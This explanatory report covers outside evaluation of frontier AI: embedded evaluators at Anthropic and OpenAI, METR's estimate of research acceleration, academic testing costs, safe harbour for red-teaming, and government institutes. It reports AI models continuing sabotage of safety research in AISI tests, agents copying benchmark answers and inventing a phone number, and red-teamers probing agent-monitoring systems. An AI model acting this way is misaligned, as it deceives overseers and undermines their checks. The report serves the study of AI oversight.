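Four weeks has not become the norm. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 later in 2025, and Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra in 2026. The Code's figure covers only most evaluations, so a shorter window does not necessarily break the Code. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given outsiders more than 20 business days.

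Time also affects the value of other kinds of access. An evaluator with three days can't make much use of a thousand pages of internal documents, but log-probabilities can partly make up for a short testing period by reducing the number of attempts a test needs. Evaluators also need time with the model after its release, because developers regularly replace their models, and once the tested version is gone, nobody outside the company can repeat the evaluation.

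## Evaluators placed inside companies and what they may publish

Embedded evaluators usually work at a company's offices and on its equipment. They can read internal records, question staff and follow up on anything unexpected. But as they learn more of the company's secrets, the company has more reason to control what they publish.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for placing evaluators inside companies, citing the break-in at Hugging Face. The models behind it were at a much earlier stage of development than those outsiders usually see, so no test of a finished model could have caught the problem. The danger from a model inside a company also depends on how well the company monitors it and responds to warnings, which outsiders can't learn by sending the model questions. Apollo sells evaluations, so it stands to gain from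 this change, but the Hugging Face case supports its point.

Early trials of embedding were small. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents, and found several weaknesses unknown to Anthropic, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. In October METR reported similar results from OpenAI, where one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had also spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system. A developer can reproduce and fix such weaknesses, so the findings are useful even to a company that doubts the evaluator's judgement.

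Developers worry that embedded evaluators will come across secrets unrelated to the evaluation. Thieves can also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take off site and imposing waiting periods when they change jobs.

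### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station resident examiners inside the largest banks. Both the examiners and the evaluators stay long enough to learn how the institution works, and both look for risks to the public before harm occurs.

Bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks. US law allows examiners to look into all the affairs of a national bank and to question its officers under oath. The bank can't send them away, and their agency can fine it or order it to stop a dangerous practice. METR works at Anthropic by invitation and has no power to demand a document or delay a model.

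Bank examiners also keep their reports confidential, but a regulator that can act on the evidence sees it. An embedded AI evaluator has no such regulator to report to, so to have an effect it mostly has to publish its findings or persuade the company. Redactions therefore do more damage in AI evaluation than secrecy does in banking.

### Anthropic's terms

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators. On 15 October it announced that it had started with METR. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. They have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and the company encourages staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

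Anthropic does not pay METR for this work. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) lists individuals, charities and government bodies such as AISI among METR's funders. It also reports that Anthropic was preparing to go public at an expected valuation of more than $2 trillion, and that its presentation to investors that week emphasized its safety measures. Anthropic therefore had a strong financial reason to want a respected evaluator's approval.

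The publication terms appear in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that quotes the announcement. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information. These terms are much better for METR than those for its review of Anthropic's August risk report, because Anthropic could have blocked that review entirely.

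Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it wants, because it made the commitment unilaterally. METR can also leave, which would embarrass Anthropic because it has advertised METR's presence. The threat of leaving is probably METR's strongest leverage.

### OpenAI's terms

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The company named the first four on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them, Apollo Research and METR, already evaluated its models regularly. The other two are Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the details that the companies and evaluators announced.

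| Evaluator | What it examines | Scale and limits | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; a further test of its monitoring is preliminarily agreed | METR sets priorities within the chosen run | Its own findings, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
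| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December | One report, covering released models only |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Some findings as the work progresses |

Goodfire's role is closer to technical help than to independent evaluation, because it writes mainly for the OpenAI staff who will use its findings. Mowshowitz also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Refusing such an offer suggests some independence, but OpenAI may try again to buy Goodfire.

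*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and desks. OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends. Transluce will see at least one model that only OpenAI's employees use, along with raw chains of thought and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. It can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

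OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information from Transluce's report. Transluce also can't publish any results on models that only employees use. This ban removes much of the public benefit of embedding evaluators, since the main argument for doing so is that models can be dangerous before release. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take complaints about access or redactions there. This is a partial remedy, since the public still can't read the evidence and the committee's members belong to the organisation under evaluation.

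Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps rumours out of the reports, but it could also keep out an employee's account of a warning that managers ignored, and there might be no other record of that warning. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as an essential part of the agreement.

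OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that the company's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before the public hears of them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding about whether a model is trustworthy if the company launches the model in the meantime.

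In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several safety researchers said the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce agrees with the critics on the main point, describing its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

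On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that, by Apollo's account, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users. Readers could learn this while the pilot was still running because Apollo had the right to describe its working conditions. An inconclusive report from Apollo should not reassure anyone if its access was too narrow to support a conclusion.

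### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed

On 5 November METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because a company whose models help to build their successors could advance faster than anyone outside can follow. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

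Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not test the unreleased models itself or ask to. It drew its own conclusions from Anthropic's measurements. Interviews gave METR some chance to notice inconsistencies, but it might not have known if the data had been selective.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

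Part of the evidence is a composite benchmark score called AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI designed. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = (points gained per year since October 2025) / (points gained per year before)

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the last year's progress would have taken nearly two years at the old pace. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other choices in the analysis, such as its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, so the benchmark alone can't show whether progress sped up substantially.

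Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's own figures understated the performance of its earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the recent pace look more unusual than it is.

METR then had to judge how much of the acceleration came from AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. One Anthropic researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Such a speedup may not accelerate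 research by the same amount, because researchers may still wait weeks for computers to run their experiments.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. It calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the answer. If the overall pace had doubled, the simplest calculation would attribute 80% of the increase to AI, so Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without it.

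Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it was confidential and could help other developers speed up. This is plausible, because a detailed account of how a laboratory doubled its speed would interest every competitor. For the same reason, developers will nearly always want to withhold the best evidence on this subject.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment. In October, two months after METR began the work, Anthropic announced much narrower categories of information that it could redact. Those terms might have let METR publish more of the evidence, but perhaps not much more, because Anthropic also regards information about compute and training as commercially sensitive. METR's next reports should show how narrow the categories are in practice.

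### What Anthropic said in August

METR also read the private version of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August with redactions. Publicly, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought that figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

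The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, and the company had some reason to think the true figure was lower. But the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such measurement. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Someone who read only the public statement could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic was sure the figure was below two, but the company was not sure.

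METR's later estimate does not prove the August statement wrong, because the factor of two in August described only the effect of AI, while the estimate of a doubling in October covered every cause. With 80% of the increase due to AI, the effect of AI alone would be about 1.8, close to what Anthropic had said. The August statement was at fault for leaving out the doubt, and the public learned of the omission only because an outsider had read both versions.

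The doubt also affected a judgement about safety. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Too close, too small and without authority

Gyges doubts that METR can act as a real check on Anthropic because METR has social ties to the industry, a small staff and no secure authority. Other critics cited by IT之家 compare the arrangement to the conflicts of interest in financial auditing and want stronger government oversight instead.

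METR has responded to criticism that it is too close to the companies it evaluates mainly by disclosing its ties and publishing its disagreements. In May, for example, METR (2026) found the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report inadequate, although it agreed with the conclusion. An evaluator that wanted only to please its host would be unlikely to publish that, or the finding about the early warning threshold. These cases are weaker evidence that an evaluator would call a model too dangerous, because METR agreed both times that the risk was low.

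The criticism of METR's size is partly out of date. In August METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so money is less of an obstacle. But two and a half people working for eleven weeks could examine only one question at one company. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every three months, which would require far more staff at each developer.

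The critics are right about authority, and neither METR nor Anthropic claims otherwise. Anthropic supports embedding because it wants to narrow the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself, without publishing details that could help criminals or competitors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes ways to make a company respond. A named senior employee would answer for the response to each report, the company would publish which recommendations it accepts, and serious unresolved problems would go to its board. If that failed, the evaluator would turn to a government body. Only this last step is outside the company's control, and it works only if that body has the power to act.

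### A public verdict without the evidence

Readers can check some of METR's assessment. They can see how the benchmark estimate changes under different assumptions and judge whether "about twice as fast" is a fair summary. They can also compare the estimate with the scores of models that Anthropic has released, and test later models once they are available. METR lists important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know which conclusions depend on undisclosed material.

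Readers can't check whether the hidden material supports those conclusions. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about it. Another evaluator could honestly read the same documents and arrive at 1.3 or 3. METR acknowledged that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, also accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary.

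People tend to drop the uncertainty when they repeat an evaluator's verdict. According to the one-line summary of a story by AP (2026), Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The summary left out the range of estimates and the restriction to well-specified tasks. Readers who went to METR's page to check how firm the figure was would find most of the best evidence missing there too.

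People can rely on an auditor's signature on a company's accounts without seeing the evidence because auditors apply agreed rules. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the study of whether humans could lose control of AI has no settled methods of measurement, so there is not yet much for an auditor to verify. She fears that researchers can't develop safety standards while they have to rely on judgements without seeing the basis for them. If outside researchers can't examine the evidence, they can't find mistakes in how the evaluator METR weighed it.

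A second evaluator with the same access could at least show whether others would interpret the evidence as METR did, much as repeat readings in Gujarat exposed unreliable auditors. OpenAI's first four evaluators won't provide this check because OpenAI has given them mostly different questions.

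## What universities can test and what limits them

A university group that tests a public model usually has no publication agreement with the developer, so it can release its tasks, code and results in full. METR, by contrast, had to leave much of its best evidence out of its report on Anthropic. But university groups rarely get early access, and unless the model is open-weight, they see only what customers see.

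### What universities add

A team led from Princeton University tested nine models on nine benchmarks for AI agents (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025). The team used a language model to search the records of some of its 21,730 runs and found agents that had looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of working them out. Other agents had booked flights with the wrong credit card. The search also showed that the official scaffold for a customer service benchmark contained examples from the test itself, so the team discarded the results of runs it had already paid for. It released the records of all the runs, and anyone can now search them for problems the team missed.

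University work usually goes through peer review, which developers' system cards normally do not. Reviewers rarely rerun an expensive test, so they mostly check its design and reasoning.

Academics can study questions that don't produce a headline score. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues gave 15 models the same tasks several times, reworded the instructions and simulated faults in the models' tools. They found that recent gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability. An average score doesn't measure reliability, because an agent that always fails the same tasks can have the same average as one that fails at random.

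Universities also have speakers of many languages and specialists in many subjects. Longpre (2025) estimates in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* that AI systems reach about a billion people in dozens of languages, and doubts that companies' testing teams have a fluent speaker of each. African research groups have built benchmarks for dozens of these languages. *AusClinBench* (2026) addresses another gap, local rules, by testing models on current Australian clinical policy. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 79.6%, and the test found no clear difference between it and two Claude models that cost several times as much. An Australian hospital could use that result to choose a model, and a general medical benchmark would not provide it.

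### A test built from physicists' own research

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-6 Astra, on whole research projects in physics. Most of the team works at universities, among them Berkeley, Caltech and Harvard. Some members belong to BenchFlow, whose software ran the tests.

The benchmark has 56 tasks written by 42 physicists, each based on a project its author had carried out. The original projects took about 270 days on average. The organisers received 182 proposed tasks and rejected most. For each task, the agent gets a short brief, like one a supervisor might give a new researcher, that doesn't specify a method. It has to read the literature, plan and carry out the work, and write a paper. A program checks the numerical results, and a second AI agent judges the paper and the record of the work against criteria the physicist wrote. To pass,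 the agent must get the numbers right and meet every criterion the physicist marked as essential.

The team tested 26 configurations, with some models run at two levels of reasoning effort. Each configuration attempted every task three times, for 168 runs, and none passed more than 46 (27%). The physicists also examined all of GPT-6 Astra's runs by hand. They concluded that it failed mainly because its reasoning was not rigorous enough and it lacked an expert's intuition, and less because of gaps in its knowledge of physics.

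Testing one configuration took 168 agent runs, and a judging agent had to grade each one. A developer could easily afford that but would have more trouble finding 42 researchers who each know from experience where a particular project tends to go wrong.

The project still depended on a developer for scoring because its judging agent was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. To check the scores, the team had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade an early round of runs. The two models' grades matched on almost all of GPT-6 Astra's runs, but Opus graded other Claude models more leniently.

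### Computing power and prices

A typical academic AI researcher could use four GPUs, the processors that run AI models, for days at a time, according to a survey in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that 85% of the respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Campus clusters in the United States usually have a few hundred GPUs for the whole campus, while the largest company clusters have tens of thousands, according to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024). Access to GPUs varies by country, and Australian universities average 355 per 1,000 active users, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025).

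GPUs matter mainly for testing open-weight models. Four GPUs are enough to run a small model and study its internal workings, but the largest models may not fit in their memory. Closed models run only on computers their developers choose, so outsiders have to pay for tokens to test them.

The cost of testing depends heavily on the model. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, running one task cost an average of $6.03 with GPT-6 Astra, $10.29 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $35.28 with Claude Fable 5.2. High prices can leave the strongest models with the least testing. *Kolab* (2026), a study of how people and agents work together, tested GPT-6 Astra on fewer cases than the other models because of limited resources.

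The Princeton-led team spent about $40,000 on its 21,730 runs. It skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on one web-browsing benchmark because it expected that test alone to cost about $20,000. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, calculates that running everything eight times to measure reliability would have cost about $320,000. Companies can spend such sums more easily. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reports that a team led from Meta let each of nine models use up to $200 on each of 341 mathematics problems, a maximum of about $614,000.

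Spending more doesn't always produce a better score. On the web-browsing benchmark, GPT-5 with one scaffold scored 42% for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with another scored 40% for $1,577. But a test on a low budget can underestimate what a model can do, as in the simulated network attacks. AISI has since found the same effect in other fields, including software engineering and healthcare. A university test on a small budget is therefore better at showing that a model can do something than at showing that it can't.

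A narrow question can still be cheap to answer well. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tested nine models on a standard laboratory problem, measuring how a material conducts and stores heat. The models had to use a simulator that was sometimes wrong and give ranges they were 95% sure contained the true values. When the simulator left out some of the physics, Claude Opus 5.5's ranges contained the true values only 62% of the time, compared with 94% for GPT-6 Astra. The main comparison took 2,511 runs, and the whole project, including follow-up experiments, cost about $3,000. The researchers work at Lawrence Livermore, a US government laboratory, but many university groups could afford the same study.

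### Staff and time

Universities compete for staff with companies that generally pay more and have more computing power. About 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004, according to the Hugging Face article. Academics also have to teach and apply for grants. Allen and Taufer report that the US National Science Foundation made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year and funded 19% of applications, down from 26%. Nobody reimburses a university for the time its staff spend on failed applications.

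A project on large AI models takes 161 days on average and typically has four contributors, according to a survey in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so a project of average length that began when GPT-6 Astra launched would have ended 86 days after the newer model came out. Peer review adds more time. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, posted their study in February 2026 and presented it at a conference in July. Most groups put their papers online before review, which shortens the wait, but early readers then see work that no reviewer has checked.

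Claude Fable 5.2 came out after Weston and colleagues had finished their main runs. They added it for $793, using the same tasks and a plan they had registered in advance. Such additions are easy when the test is cheap and automatic. Keeping a large leaderboard current is harder, and Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* has stopped adding new models while the team works on measuring reliability.

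Benchmarks can also become outdated. On the Princeton leaderboard's test of reproducing scientific papers, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score with the original scaffold, at 51.1%. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 95.5% with a better scaffold and some corrections to the grading, and the team declared the benchmark solved.

The model may change during a study. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model with another version under the same name without telling users, so a group's early and later runs may test different models.

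### How many runs it takes to find a rare fault

Money matters most when a fault is rare. As with a model's repeated attempts at a task, the chance of seeing a fault at least once in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Here p is the chance of the fault in each run, which is 0.0001 for a fault that appears once in 10,000 runs. The table gives the cost at an assumed $2 a run and at the average price of a Claude Fable 5.2 task in *MKA*.

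| Runs | Chance of seeing the fault | Cost at $2 a run | Cost at $35.28 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 26% | $6,000 | about $106,000 |
| 30,000 | 95% | $60,000 | about $1.06 million |

The assumed price of $2 is realistic for short tasks. Weston and colleagues paid about $1.66 per run for Claude Fable 5.2.

If a fault occurs once in 10,000 runs, a group that can afford only 3,000 runs will probably miss it. If the group sees no faults, it can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. That may not be reassuring for a widely used product, since a model that handles a million tasks a day would fail 100 times a day even at one fault in 10,000 runs.

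The formula overstates the chance of seeing the fault if runs are not independent. Suppose the group writes 3,000 different tasks and runs each ten times. If the fault depends entirely on the task, all ten runs of a task will give the same result. The 30,000 runs reveal no more than 3,000 would, and the chance of seeing the fault falls from 95% to 26%. If the fault occurs at random within each run, repeats are as useful as new tasks. Most faults probably fall between these two cases.

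Repeated runs can give similar results. When Arnal and colleagues ran two models three times each on 72 mathematics problems, each model got the same result every time on 69 of them. These results about success at mathematics may not apply to rare faults. Still, an evaluator looking for rare faults should usually spend its money on more varied tasks before it pays for repeats. Good tasks also take specialists' time, however.

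Testers can also focus on the kinds of requests they expect to cause faults. If one kind raises the fault rate to 1 in 100, 300 runs have a 95% chance of producing the fault at least once, and at $2 a run they cost $600. Such a test can show that the fault exists, but not how often ordinary users will encounter it.

### Account bans and the safe-harbour proposal

Searching for faults like this can mean sending requests that a developer's terms of service forbid. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, examined the policies of seven developers and found that rules meant to stop misuse also discourage honest testing. According to Stanford HAI's summary for policymakers, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, researchers could either wait for approval from a company's access programme, which might never reply, or start work and risk losing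 their accounts.

A ban can end a project, since the same model may not be available from any other supplier. Some researchers also worry that breaking the rules would hurt their chances of a job at the company, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk about the proposal. This concern is serious because most new PhDs in the field go into industry.

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers voluntarily promise not to sue researchers for good-faith safety testing (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts for it (a technical safe harbour). These protections would apply even if the findings embarrassed the company. In return, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, researchers would have to protect privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the business.

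The main difficulty is telling a researcher from an attacker, because both may send the same requests. A criminal could claim to be doing research, and a company that waits to investigate could let an attack continue. The proposal would have independent reviewers assess researchers' applications, which would also stop a developer from admitting only researchers it expects to be friendly. But reviewing applications takes time, and someone has to pay the reviewers.

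A company's promise not to sue doesn't bind prosecutors or anyone else a test affects. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for Congress to protect independent safety research. A law could protect researchers more firmly than a promise that a company can withdraw.

### Reporting flaws to everyone affected

Researchers who find a flaw also need somewhere to report it. Software companies have long had systems for this, and Longpre says Google paid researchers $12 million in one year for finding flaws in its software. Those systems mostly cover traditional security problems. Someone who finds another kind of AI flaw, such as a way to make a chatbot give dangerous advice, often keeps quiet, emails one company or posts about it on social media.

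In 2025 Longpre and a group of experts from universities, industry and civil society proposed a coordinated reporting system instead. Whoever found a flaw would fill in a standard form with enough detail for others to reproduce it and judge how urgent it is. One method of getting past safeguards may work on models from several developers and on products that other companies have built with them, so the report would go to every organisation that could help fix the flaw, including suppliers of training data in some cases. However, telling more people makes a dangerous method more likely to leak before everyone has fixed the flaw, and some AI flaws have no quick fix.

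A Princeton-led experiment shows how researchers can handle disclosure without such a system. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, but it invented a phone number for Apple's review form. The experiment cost about $1,000, nearly all of it spent checking repeatedly whether Apple had approved the app. Because agents might soon flood the store with apps, the researchers told Apple their results four weeks before publishing them.

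Developers have adopted parts of these proposals. By April 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had begun offering rewards for reports of some AI flaws, but Longpre said that researchers still lacked legal protection for work outside traditional security. According to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026), HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Its terms protect researchers only where an organisation accepts them, and it is unclear which leading AI developers have. In May 2026, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues were still asking developers for legal safe harbours and early access to models.

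### Public computers, free credits and shared results

Public computing gives researchers processors that no AI company can withdraw. In the United States, the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. Its users depend on government budgets and on whoever allocates the computing time. Allen and Taufer note that current funding for ACCESS, an older national programme, ends in 2027. They also report that researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of the users of such national resources between 2014 and 2023. Public computers help most with open-weight models, since developers of closed models don't share the weights.

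Free credits from developers pay for tests of closed models. OpenAI and Google gave credits to the Princeton leaderboard, which ranks their models, although foundations and the university also funded it. Adan and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who rely on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that could cost them access, even if the company never asks for anything. Credits can also make comparisons uneven, because a group with free access to one company's models can test them more thoroughly than its rivals' models. But some groups would struggle without credits. Using models in less widely supported languages costs more for the same amount of useful output, and providers charge in dollars, so a group testing such a language in a country with a weak currency pays more than most.

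*FutureSim* (2026), a test of how agents adapt to news, reduced the cost of testing closed models by using subscriptions for programmers, at about $220 a month per provider. The paper estimates that paying by the token might have cost ten times as much for the most expensive models. This method works only while companies keep selling heavy use at a low fixed price.

Groups can also save money by sharing results. *Messier* (2026) makes about $10,000 worth of agent tests public so that others don't have to pay for them again. The EvalEval Coalition, a research group, has created a common format for sharing test results, and Hugging Face hosts the collection. But sharing also makes many studies depend on the same runs, so one mistake can spread to all of them. The leaked examples in the customer service benchmark came from its official software, so any group that used that software without checking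 it would have had the same problem.

Testers can also run fewer tasks. The Hugging Face article reports that this can cut the cost of some question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 or more and still rank the models in nearly the same order. For agents, the best methods cut the cost only by a factor of two to three and a half. These methods drop tasks that do little to separate one model from another. A fault that appears once in 10,000 runs hardly affects a ranking, and a shorter test is even less likely to find it.

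## Government testing institutes

Public bodies in some countries can sometimes both get a model before its release and make a developer answer questions, while university groups can rarely do either. The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute (AISI), the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the European Union has the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act for the most capable models.

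| Body | How it gets models | What can follow a bad result | Tests in 2026 include | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | By agreement with developers | Publication and advice | Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K3 | Summaries, technical reports, free testing software |
| CAISI (US) | By agreement with developers | Advice to a government that has used export controls against a developer | Kimi K3, jointly with AISI | Joint reports, draft guidance on methods |
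| AI Office (EU) | By law since August 2026, though often still by agreement | Orders to change a model, and fines | Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, tested by the EU's cybersecurity agency | Guidance and enforcement news |

### Access by agreement and access by law

An institute that relies on voluntary agreements has to negotiate with the developer over which version of a model it gets and for how long. The developer can refuse or offer less access, and risks only its reputation. But agreements can start before release and cover things a law might not mention. For example, developers treat AISI as a trusted partner and let it switch off some of their safety filters, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

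When the law requires access, the authority decides what it needs and the developer has to comply. The EU's AI Office can demand documents, carry out evaluations and request access to models, and it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, points out in the article that blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own", so the Commission doesn't first have to show that the model is dangerous.

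Access by voluntary agreement can still be faster. AISI had published an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview by 20 April 2026. The EU spent months asking for access to Mythos, reached an agreement in principle in June and received a model in September. Neither body had a legal right to the model in the spring, so the difference probably came from AISI's longer relationship with Anthropic, whose models it had tested before release since 2024.

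Legal powers may also influence a negotiation before anyone uses them. While Anthropic was still withholding access, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers began in August, IAPP reported. Anthropic agreed to provide access before then. The Commission has not said whether pressure led Anthropic to agree.

### What AISI tests and publishes

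*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that AISI has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. AISI can also test open-weight models without anyone's permission. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, near several of the main developers. It also belongs to the Alignment Project, a coalition that funds outside research and in February 2026 announced its first 60 grants and a total budget of £27 million.

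Much of AISI's published testing in 2026 concerns hacking. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated network attacks. In July AISI reported that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This matters to any government that relies on closed models' safeguards, because criminals may soon be able to download similarly capable models without those safeguards.

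AISI also tests whether models would sabotage research on AI safety. In one kind of test, the model has to decide whether to continue a sabotage attempt that is already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued in 7% of cases, compared with 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and none for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI was willing to publish these results even though they embarrass a company whose cooperation it needs. It advises interpreting them cautiously because models increasingly recognise tests and the tests cover few kinds of misbehaviour.

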